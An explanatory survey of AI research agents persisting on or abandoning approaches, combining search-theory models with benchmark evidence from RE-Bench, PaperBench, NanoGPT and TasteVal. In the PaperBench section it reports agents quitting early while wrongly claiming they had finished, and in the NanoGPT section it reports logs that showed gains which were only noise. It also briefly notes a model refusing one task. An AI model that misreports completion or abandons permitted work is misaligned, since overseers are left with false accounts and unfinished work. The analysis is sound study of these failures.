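# Persistence on failing approaches and poor pivoting by AI research agents

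## When to persist and when to switch: definitions and a worked example

An AI research agent is a language model that repeatedly runs commands, starts experiments, reads the results and chooses its next step, without a person approving each step. Companies and academic groups give these agents machine-learning tasks that would take a human researcher hours or days, such as making code faster, training a small model to a higher score, or answering the question behind an unpublished paper. The results matter because many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research.

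By mid-2026 the better agents could handle most of the engineering, but they were less reliable at deciding where to put their effort. Some kept refining an approach that had stopped improving their results, some dropped a good idea after one poor test, and some submitted their work with most of their time left. Whether these were mistakes depends on what else the agent could have done with the same hours. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for things when each look uses time or other resources, offers a way to work that out.

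### The loop and its budgets

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. It becomes an agent when combined with a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and calls it in a loop. At each step, the scaffold sends the model its context, which is all the text the model can see, including the task and the record of earlier steps. The model replies with a command, such as one to launch a training run. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again.

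In the broad sense, an agent's scaffold is everything except the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "harness" for the part that runs the loop and determines when to stop, but notes that many people use "harness" and "scaffold" loosely. Any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a finding about one model in one scaffold may not carry over to another. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with every command, output and written thought.

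The loop ends when the agent submits its work or the budget runs out. A budget can limit clock time, computing time on graphics chips, money, or tokens, the word fragments that providers count to measure a model's use. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, gave an agent running on GPT-5 twelve hours and $10 of model use per task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, allowed six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for graphics chips.

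An agent rarely reaches all of these limits at once. Claude Opus 4.8 finished both of the main runs by Kirgis and colleagues having spent less than half of its model budget, while GPT-5.6 Sol, in a repeat of one of them, spent the same budget in full in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. An agent therefore has to know which budget is scarce before it can tell whether an experiment will use much of it. An overnight training run uses many chip-hours and hardly any tokens, while rereading a long draft uses many tokens and hardly any chip-hours.

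### Fixation, premature abandonment and early stopping

To pivot is to leave one approach for a substantially different one. Fixation is continuing to refine an approach after the evidence favours switching. Premature abandonment is pivoting before the evidence against an approach is strong enough. Early stopping is ending the whole run while budget remains and the goal is unmet.

These failures all produce a disappointing final score, which is one reason people confuse them, but fixing one can worsen another. Telling an agent to keep going may prevent early stopping but deepen fixation, while telling it to try something new may break a fixation but cause a good idea to be lost. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a study of agents in a research environment called Station, treats both rigid and volatile research directions as failures. The study uses a prompt that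 has an agent review its recent experiments for signs that it pivoted after a few failures it never understood, or that it worked endlessly on a single futile class of methods. The agent then writes a policy for when to pivot and stores it in its private memory.

A single run can contain all of these errors. In one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, Opus 4.8 had to design a detector that flags when a certain kind of model is receiving data that no longer resemble what it can handle. Within fourteen hours, it ruled out all six approaches it had considered, based on tests that the researchers judged too small to justify this. It then decided to argue that no such detector could exist, and kept to that plan through ten rounds of rejection by AI reviewers. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

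The same run shows why a report that an agent "backtracked" can be ambiguous. Opus 4.8 did a lot of local backtracking, which means undoing or repeating steps within the current approach. For example, it reran experiments and added checks when reviewers complained. But after those first hours it did no project-level backtracking, which means discarding the approach and returning to exploration. The scaffold would have allowed this, since Opus 4.8 could start subagents (helper agents) with a clean context and no knowledge of the failed attempts, and it routinely used subagents for other jobs.

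### The switching rule

Search theory offers a standard for judging whether persisting or switching is an error. An agent should continue with an approach only while its expected gain per unit of resources exceeds that of the best alternative, regardless of the resources already used. Psychologists have found in experiments on sunk costs that people often let what they have already put in sway them.

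The "best alternative" can be a different method, a fresh run at the same task with an emptied context, or stopping, if someone has a better use for the leftover budget. On most benchmarks unused hours have no value, so using them is better than submitting early if there is any real chance of improvement.

The rule has an exact form for a classic puzzle about an object lost in one of several boxes. Box *i* holds the object with probability *p*, and each search of that box takes time *t* and finds the object with probability *q* if it is there. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, credit the solution to David Blackwell: the searcher always picks the box with the highest *p* × *q* ÷ *t*, revising the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each failure. After *m* failed searches of a box, its priority is *p* × *q* × (1 − *q*)^*m* ÷ *t*, where *p*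 is the initial probability. Failed searches lower a box's priority because they are evidence that the object is elsewhere, but the hours already spent do not enter the formula.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) considers research and development projects with independent, uncertain payoffs that are revealed only after someone pays to develop them. If every project offers the same prize for success, the best one to try next is the one with the highest probability of success per dollar.

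When payoffs differ, the option worth most on its own is not always the best one to try first. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop a process called alpha, which will save 100 or 55 with equal odds, or omega, which will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and, taken alone, worth far more (55.5 against 19.7). Yet starting with omega is worth slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 against 55.9), because the firm can stop if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if it fails. An ambitious long shot can therefore be worth trying first. The agents described by Kirgis and colleagues did start with their most ambitious hypotheses, but they gave up on them after too little testing.

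### A worked example

Suppose an agent must push a small model past a target score and has two independent approaches. Approach A works with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3. Each test takes an hour. If an approach works, a test reaches the target half the time, since the agent may pick poor settings or get an unlucky random start. If the approach does not work, the test always fails.

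An hour on A succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and an hour on B with probability 0.15, so the agent starts with A. If the test fails, either A works and the test missed it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), or A does not work (0.40). The chance that A works is now 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.429, and the next hour on A succeeds with probability 0.214, which is still higher than B's 0.15. After a second failure, the chance that A works drops to 0.273 and the next hour on A succeeds with probability 0.136. This is lower than B's 0.15, so the agent should switch.

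Now weaken the test, so that it succeeds only one time in five when the approach works. Each failure says less, and A keeps its lead for much longer:

| Failed tests of A | Chance A works (test succeeds 1 in 2) | Success in next hour on A | Chance A works (test succeeds 1 in 5) | Success in next hour on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.214 | 0.545 | 0.109 |
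| 2 | 0.273 | 0.136 | 0.490 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.434 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.381 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.330 | 0.066 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.282 | 0.056 |
| *First hour on B* | | *0.150* | | *0.060* |

With the weak test, the agent should switch after six failures instead of two. If the test succeeded one time in ten, it should switch after twelve. If the test never misses, one try is conclusive, and the rule reduces to ranking approaches by *p* ÷ *t*. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) traces this result to Richard Bellman in 1957.

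After switching to B, the agent may still need to return to A. Under the stronger test, if B also fails once, its chance of success in the next hour falls to 0.088, while A's is still 0.136, so the agent should go back to A. The best order for the first six hours, as long as nothing succeeds, is A, A, B, A, B, A. Because each failure lowers an approach's chance of success, choosing the approach with the better chance each hour also gives the highest chance of success within any fixed number of hours.

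With the same numbers, each error lowers the chance of reaching the target within six hours. The best order reaches it 66% of the time. An agent that stays on A for all six hours reaches it 59% of the time, and more time could not raise that above 60%. An agent that drops A after one failure and gives B the other five hours succeeds 50% of the time, and one that quits altogether after two failures of A succeeds 45% of the time.

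With the weak test, though, spending six straight hours on A is the best possible plan, and it succeeds 44% of the time. Leaving A for good after two failures cuts that to 35%. The same six failed attempts at A could therefore reflect fixation in one of the two trajectories and good judgement in the other, so a count of repeated attempts cannot by itself prove fixation. One also has to know how likely each attempt was to succeed if the idea was sound, and what alternatives were available.

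### Set-up costs and the Gittins index

Real alternatives are rarely ready to test. Suppose B needs three hours of coding before its first one-hour test. Comparing only the next hour of work would never favour B, because B cannot succeed while it is still being coded. The agent instead needs to consider the best average rate of success that B can offer over some stretch of work, including the coding time.

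The Gittins index, which John Gittins developed in the 1970s, is this kind of average. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* defines it as the expected reward from an option up to some stopping point, divided by the expected time up to that point. Both are discounted for delay, and the stopping point is the one that makes the ratio largest. The theorem is that always working on the option with the highest index maximises total expected discounted reward. Weber lists dividing research time among open problems as one application, and Bui and colleagues note that Blackwell's rule for boxes is also a Gittins index policy.

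Without discounting, B's success rate per hour is highest over the three hours of coding and up to three tests. That stretch succeeds with probability 0.2625 and takes 5.6 hours on average, a rate of 0.047 per hour. With the stronger test, A falls below that rate after its fourth failure, which is twice as many failures as would justify switching if B needed no set-up.

The index also includes the value of what an agent might learn. In one of Weber's examples, one drug has two successes and three failures, and another has six successes and seven failures. The less-tested drug has a lower estimated chance of success (0.43 against 0.47), but the doctor should try it next because a good result would reveal more, and the doctor could use that knowledge for a long time afterwards.

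This analysis applies only imperfectly to real projects. The omissions Weitzman lists include binding deadlines, learning that carries over from one option to another, and pay-as-you-go research that a firm can abandon halfway. Agents routinely face all three. If three hours remain and B needs four, staying with A is right however poor it looks. If both approaches share a faulty data loader, a failure of A is evidence against B too. But if A and B are rival diagnoses of one bug and only one can be true, each failure of A makes B more likely. With the probabilities above and the stronger test, the two would be equally likely after a single failure. The hardest difficulty is that the agent has to guess the 0.6 and the 0.3, as does anyone who later judges its choices.

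### What different studies can see

Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty because the experimenter sets the odds and can calculate the right moment to switch. However, the tasks are simple games, very different from a research project.

Fixed-budget benchmarks use realistic tasks and record when each run ended, so they show early stopping directly. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 submitted after minimal exploration on tasks that allowed two to twelve hours. Fixation is harder to detect from a final score. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that two runs with the same score look alike even if the agent experimented carefully in one and tuned blindly in the other.

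Yan and colleagues compared trajectories instead. They counted as a pivot any edit that changed the underlying model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation scheme. On seven data-science competitions, people pivoted in 25% of the steps from one version of their code to the next. GPT-5.4-mini pivoted in 9% of steps in a scaffold called Codex, which works on one solution at a time, and in 58% in MLEvolve, which maintains several branches. In the three steps after a pivot, MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out, while the human competitors made a small net gain. Pivot rates describe how an agent searches, but showing that it searches badly also requires some measure of what happens after the pivots.

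Reading the full logs also reveals the agent's stated reasons, but it brings in the reader's own judgement. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about whether their agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or had locked in to a belief, and they acknowledge that they may have been quicker to notice the failures they expected. They worked from five runs, two of which were pilots.

Rerunning an agent with one condition changed gives firmer evidence about causes. To test whether the agent was short of budget or ideas, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their best GPT-5 runs another twelve hours and ten dollars, and in separate runs supplied a hint containing the core idea of the human solution. Timed trials against human experts show what someone else achieved on the same task in the same number of hours. This is some evidence of how good the best alternative was, though it doesn't reveal the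 odds the agent faced.

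## Timed trials against human experts in research engineering

If human experts in a timed trial keep improving long after the agents have levelled off, further improvement was possible in the time the agents had left. The agents may have stuck with the wrong approach, stopped too soon, or lacked the skill to do better.

RE-Bench set the pattern for these comparisons. Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, released it in November 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts across seven research-engineering tasks, and had agents attempt the same tasks.

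### RE-Bench

In each task, the participant tries to raise or lower a number, such as the running time of a program. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes explains that the designers often add a twist so that a model cannot just reuse a memorised solution. One task is to build a language model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentiation, which standard designs rely on. Another, called Optimize LLM Foundry, is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model.

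Because the raw results come in different units, METR scales them so that a human-written solution scores 1. METR can then average scores across tasks, though a very high score on one task can make up for weak scores on others.

The best agents of 2024, which ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

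Wijk and colleagues found that the agents held on to wrong assumptions and mismanaged their resources, and that most of their solutions scored near zero. A wrong assumption can keep an agent fixated on one approach. If the agent explains away failed tests, it never lowers its estimate of how likely the approach is to work, so that approach always looks like the best one to try next.

### How short runs add up to a long budget

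RE-Bench uses best-of-k scoring, in which an agent attempts the task several times and only its best attempt counts. This is why agents beat the experts at two hours and nearly matched them at eight, even though most of the agents' solutions scored near zero.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with a 32-hour budget per task, in which Gemini 3 Pro made 16 attempts of up to two hours each and the highest score counted. To estimate how much that score depended on luck, the company ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and noted the best score in each sample. If an attempt can be drawn more than once, as is usual with this technique, the best of the 24 appears in only about half of the samples, so a single outstanding run can have a large effect on the result.

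The 32-hour human score in RE-Bench comes from four separate eight-hour attempts, not from one person working for 32 hours. At this budget, the benchmark compares those four attempts with a larger number of shorter agent runs.

This makes it hard to infer persistence from the curves. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in a two-hour run and would achieve nothing more with extra time. Its chance of having at least one good solution is 10% after one run, 34% after four and 81% after sixteen. Plotted against total hours, its results improve steadily from 2 to 32 hours, even though no run lasts longer than two hours. An agent that worked on one attempt for 32 hours and gradually corrected its mistakes could produce the same curve.

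A flat curve is ambiguous too. Suppose the average chance of a good solution is still 10% per run, but the agent has a 20% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others, because it makes the same wrong assumption every time. Sixteen runs per task would then produce a good solution on 49% of tasks, and more runs could not raise that above 50%. Fresh attempts help much less when every attempt fails for the same reason than when the agent fails by bad luck. Four different experts probably vary more in their assumptions than sixteen runs of one model, which may be part of why the humans gained more from a larger budget.

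Best-of-k also requires a way to tell which attempt is best. On most RE-Bench tasks the agent can see its score, but on one, the Scaling Law Experiment, the score is hidden. Google DeepMind therefore used the average score across runs for that task instead of the maximum. Many real research projects have no reliable score, so a laboratory that ran an agent sixteen times might not recognise the one good result.

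### PaperBench: o1 against machine-learning PhDs

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, offers a more direct view of persistence because it follows single runs for up to 36 hours. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing their own code, running the experiments and submitting a script that would reproduce the results on a fresh machine. They could browse the internet but could not use the original authors' code.

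The grading allows partial credit. For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors wrote a detailed list of requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. The requirements cover whether the code is correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. A language model, o3-mini, judged whether each requirement was met, and the final score is a weighted average. The agents never saw these lists and had to work out from the paper what mattered.

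For the human comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, graded them after a week, and extended only the best one for each paper. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks. Their recorded hours included time when experiments ran unattended, such as overnight.

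On the three papers where the human attempts continued to 48 hours, the experts reached 41.4% and OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%. In a 36-hour run, o1 led in the early hours, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that the experts were slow to score points because they first had to digest the paper.

This comparison favours the humans. Their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is the average of three. The participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Four of the human attempts also had a faster graphics chip than the agents did. The experts' lead at 48 hours therefore overstates how far ahead of o1 a typical PhD working without AI would have been. These advantages do less to explain why o1 gained so little after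 its first hour, since that finding compares o1 only with itself.

Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but did not work out how to improve its submission afterwards. Two other results in the paper fit that account. o1 scored 43.4% on a simpler version of the benchmark, which grades only whether the code looks correct, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. Each final script also had up to 12 hours to reproduce the results, but the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average. These replications take human experts at least several days, so the short runtimes suggest that the agents seldom ran experiments at close to the scale of the original papers.

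*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which used the code-only version of PaperBench, limited its agents to one hour because the original study had found little improvement after that point. The limit saved money, but it also prevented the experiments from testing whether newer agents made better use of a longer run.

### Removing the option to stop

In the main PaperBench experiment, agents had up to 12 hours but could end the run whenever they chose. Starace and colleagues read a selection of the logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, claiming either that it had completed the replication or that it had met a problem it could not solve. None of the agents, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, planned well for the limited time.

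An agent that wrongly believes it has finished has failed to check its work against the paper, while an agent that declares a problem unsolvable has given up on its current approach and every alternative. The paper does not count how often each mistake occurred.

The researchers then built a version of the scaffold, called IterativeAgent, that took away the model's ability to end the run. It also had new prompts that encouraged the model to work through the task in small pieces. The effect varied greatly between models:

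| Model | Average score when free to stop | Average score with IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The scores of o3-mini and o1 rose sharply, so stopping early had probably lowered their earlier scores considerably. But IterativeAgent changed both the prompts and the option to stop, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The new prompts could have helped o1 even in the hours it would have used anyway.

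Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result is the best evidence that the prompts mattered. Unlike other models, it had not tended to finish early, so removing the option to stop could help it less, yet its score dropped by about five points. Starace and colleagues think their prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept the original prompts and only removed the option to stop, but they did not test this.

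Extending o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its average score only from 24.4% to 26.0%, a much smaller gain than the change of scaffold produced. An agent that keeps running does not necessarily keep making progress. The extra time was also expensive, since the researchers estimate that a 12-hour run on one paper costs $400 in model use.

All of these models are now old, but some later ones also stop early, as GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 did on AutoLab.

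### Later scores on RE-Bench

Models have improved greatly on RE-Bench since 2024, though different groups score it in different ways. METR has released logs in which each run either passes or fails. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a web page that compiles these logs, lists success rates for 36 models, including these:

| Model | Success rate on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
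| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The Stanford AIMS Lab page does not give the pass mark or say how much time each agent had, so these figures cannot be placed on the original curves for 2, 8 and 32 hours. The trend is also uneven, since GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the older GPT-5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor. With only seven tasks, one unusually good or bad result can change a model's rate a lot.

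Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results also show how much the scoring method matters. Its success rate was 3%, yet METR wrote in April 2025 that the model showed impressive research ability on a subset of RE-Bench where it could see its true performance. Both can be true because a pass mark gives no credit for substantial progress that falls short, and because a model that rarely passes in a single run can have a reasonable chance of passing at least once in many. If the chance of passing were 3.4% on every task, sixteen independent attempts would include at least one pass 42% of the time.

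METR's 2025 tests of o3 also used a subset of five tasks, and o3 did worse on them than some other models. In the LessWrong discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, one reader advised against reading much into this because the sample was small.

Google DeepMind has kept the continuous scores and the 32-hour budget, which makes its results easier to compare with the original study. It leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. In November 2025, it found that Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the other three.

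The average had risen further by February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 for that model in Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both exceed the human-written solution's score of 1. On Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution takes 94. Google DeepMind counts this as double the human score. If the average again covers five equally weighted tasks, the other four would average about 1.09, and much of the model's lead over the human solution would come from this task.

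An average above 1 does not settle whether agents now beat people at 32 hours, because 1 is the score of a fixed human-written solution. The human result at 32 hours is the best of several experts' attempts and could be higher or lower. The scores also come from many two-hour runs, so they show that Gemini 3.1 Pro often finds a strong solution quickly, but not that it would make good use of an eight-hour or 32-hour run. Claude Opus 4.6 is already so close to the maximum score on the pass/fail version that later models can show almost no improvement there.

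### Do people still gain more from a large budget?

As of July 2026, people still did better than AI agents on at least one demanding task. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had competed in it for well over a year and had already found most of the easy improvements. The agents started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds.

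METR measured budgets in dollars instead of hours, counting the cost of both the model and its experiments. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human experts would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the experts only when the budget is smaller than that.

To estimate what human improvements cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model judge the effort behind recent improvements. Both methods suggested that each 1% gain in training speed took roughly 16 hours of skilled work, or about $2,500. After spending more than $10,000 on six agent runs, METR estimated expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,000. At $3,000, human experts would have made training about 1.2% faster. The best agents could match that, but fell behind with larger budgets.

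GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were the models with a horizon of zero. Their logs appeared to show steady progress, but when METR retested their final programs, it found no improvement over the starting point. The apparent gains were noise, because training time varies slightly from run to run even when the code stays the same. An agent can make a useless change, get a lucky timing, record a new best, and then keep the change and build on it. The log tracks the best result so far, so it never shows a decline.

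The worked example on switching assumed that a bad approach could never pass a test. When false successes are possible, an agent may persist with a useless approach because the evidence seems to support it. Advice to switch after several failures would not help, since the agent believes it is succeeding. It would need to repeat its measurements before accepting a gain.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimates that the contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the changes proposed by the best models. The agents' experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold encouraged waste by giving agents constant access to a large set of graphics chips. It expects a better scaffold would make the same gains cheaper, but probably not larger.

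METR explains the agents' diminishing returns by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent quickly and cheaply picks the apples it can reach, which are the kinds of improvement it is able to make. A second run gains less because it looks for the same apples. People pick more slowly but can reach more of the tree.

If that account is right, the plateau is not always a failure to pivot. An agent that has found every improvement it can has no better approach to switch to, and stopping would save money. Showing that it chose poorly would require evidence that it could have carried out a better approach. The score curves from RE-Bench, PaperBench and the NanoGPT test do not provide that evidence, because in all three the agent both chooses the approach and carries it out.

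The estimated cost of human progress in the NanoGPT comparison is also uncertain. It rests largely on two interviews, and METR warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. If people needed $5,000 for each 1% gain, the agents would stay ahead for longer. METR also could not rule out that the models' developers had trained them on NanoGPT, which would make the agents look better than they would on an unfamiliar problem.

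People's advantage at larger budgets may not last. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI research abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR expects that agents' returns on a larger budget will eventually stop diminishing faster than people's. Hiring people would then not be the better choice at any budget.

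## Timed trials against human experts in choosing experiments

A plateau is easier to interpret if the agent that chooses the experiments does not also have to code them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two jobs. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whether a model or a human expert is directing it, so weak coding cannot explain why one Researcher does worse than another.

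### The tasks, the budget and the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new machine-learning tasks and keep the details secret so that future models cannot learn the answers in training. The tasks involve text and images, and include choosing training data, training language models from scratch, fine-tuning existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published one unused task as an example. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of web text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and the score depends on how well a small model trained on that selection predicts new text.

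Each run had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a powerful graphics chip, and 120 hours of clock time. Only the hours when the chip was busy counted towards the 40, so the Researcher could think and read between experiments without using up computing time. It ran one experiment at a time and could watch the results come in and cancel the experiment at any point. It saw how each submission scored on a validation set, but the final result came from a separate test set whose scores it never saw.

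The Coder was not allowed to make research decisions. One monitoring model rejected any experiment description that left such decisions to the Coder, and another rejected any report that contained advice.

The 24 human experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant literature before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, while each model's score was the average of its six attempts. This difference in scoring favours the humans.

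### How the compute multiplier works

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. Two runs seldom finish with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the weaker run's final score. They count the full 40 hours for the weaker run and, for the stronger run, the hours it took to first reach that score.

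Suppose that a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. Four imaginary models would then be rated as follows:

| Model's run | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 1.0 after 16 hours and ends at 1.20 | 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5 | 1.20 |
| Reaches 1.0 after 16 hours and ends at 1.01 | 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5 | 1.01 |
| Improves slowly and reaches 0.9 after 40 hours | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 | 0.90 |
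| Reaches 0.9 after 5 hours and never improves again | 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 | 0.90 |

The last two models get the same multiplier, although one improved throughout and the other was stuck for 35 hours. The first two also get the same multiplier, because progress after passing the expert doesn't count. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also report a performance multiplier, which is the final score on this scale, regardless of how long the model took.

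The measure also uses GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as extra baselines, comparing each model with whichever of the two is closer to it in release date. If a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the new model gets a multiplier of 2.4. This lets the measure register some progress beyond the experts' best scores, but it also means that a recent model's multiplier is estimated from several comparisons.

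### How the models compared with the experts

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models in the main comparison. Its compute multiplier was 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert attempt. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, which includes a salary of $119 an hour.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
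|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 37.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 23.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Best expert attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |

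The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide mainly because the multipliers vary widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, though scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its result. On RE-Bench, people pulled ahead when the budget was longer, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that the experts in these trials would overtake the models if the budget went beyond 40 hours.

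Splitting the work between two agents could have hurt the models' performance, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split, and the difference was well within the margin of error. It did about three times as many training runs as under the split but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to act on random variation in the validation score.

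### Are models getting faster or reaching higher scores?

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration. This might suggest that newer models reach the same scores sooner without reaching much higher ones.

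That cannot explain the results of models that finish below the expert they are compared with. Their compute multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the model's final score, divided by a fixed 40 hours. The model's speed doesn't affect the multiplier, so only a higher final score can raise it. The multiplier grows faster than the score because the expert's progress slows down. In the imaginary example, the expert spends the last 20 hours going from 0.9 to 1.0. A model that raises its final score from 0.9 to 1.0 improves its score by 11% but doubles its multiplier.

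The performance multiplier rose from 0.70 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 1.01 for Opus 4.8, as models approached the level of the experts.

Models that have passed the experts have since improved mostly in speed. From Opus 5.0 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by 78% and the performance multiplier by only 3%. Performance could have risen further, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that the best possible scores are far better than the experts' scores. The models may have kept searching in too narrow an area, or further improvement may be very hard for anyone to find in 40 hours.

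Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the results as if every run had ended early. With a cut-off at 5 hours, the performance multiplier doubles every 10.5 months instead of every 14.6. This would be consistent with newer models having their biggest advantage early in a run, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that the two doubling times really differ.

### Plateaus, repeated experiments and changes of direction

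TasteVal cannot show whether a Researcher would have stopped early, because the rules require it to use the whole compute budget and the scaffold does not let it quit. Only 1.3% of model runs reached the clock-time limit, and none of the human runs did. In preliminary tests, the Coder did sometimes give up when it was making too little progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn added safeguards to restart it.

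The older models levelled off early. o1 often struggled to improve much on its first solution and typically resorted to hyperparameter sweeps, trying different values for settings such as the learning rate. Its multiplier of 0.07 implies that the best experts needed about three hours to match o1's 40-hour result. Because o1 and the experts used the same Coder, this is better evidence of poor choices than o1's plateau on PaperBench, where it also had to write the code.

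Later models use long runs better. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their test score, compared with only 21% of GPT-5's. Still, more than half of Fable 5.1's runs did not improve in that time. Jaffe and Sherburn do not report this figure for the experts, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 drew wrong conclusions because of the same weakness in METR's NanoGPT test.

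Skipping the repeats may not have hurt Fable 5.1 much on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and found that random variation was roughly a fifth as large as the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Skipping repeats would do more harm on a project with noisier results.

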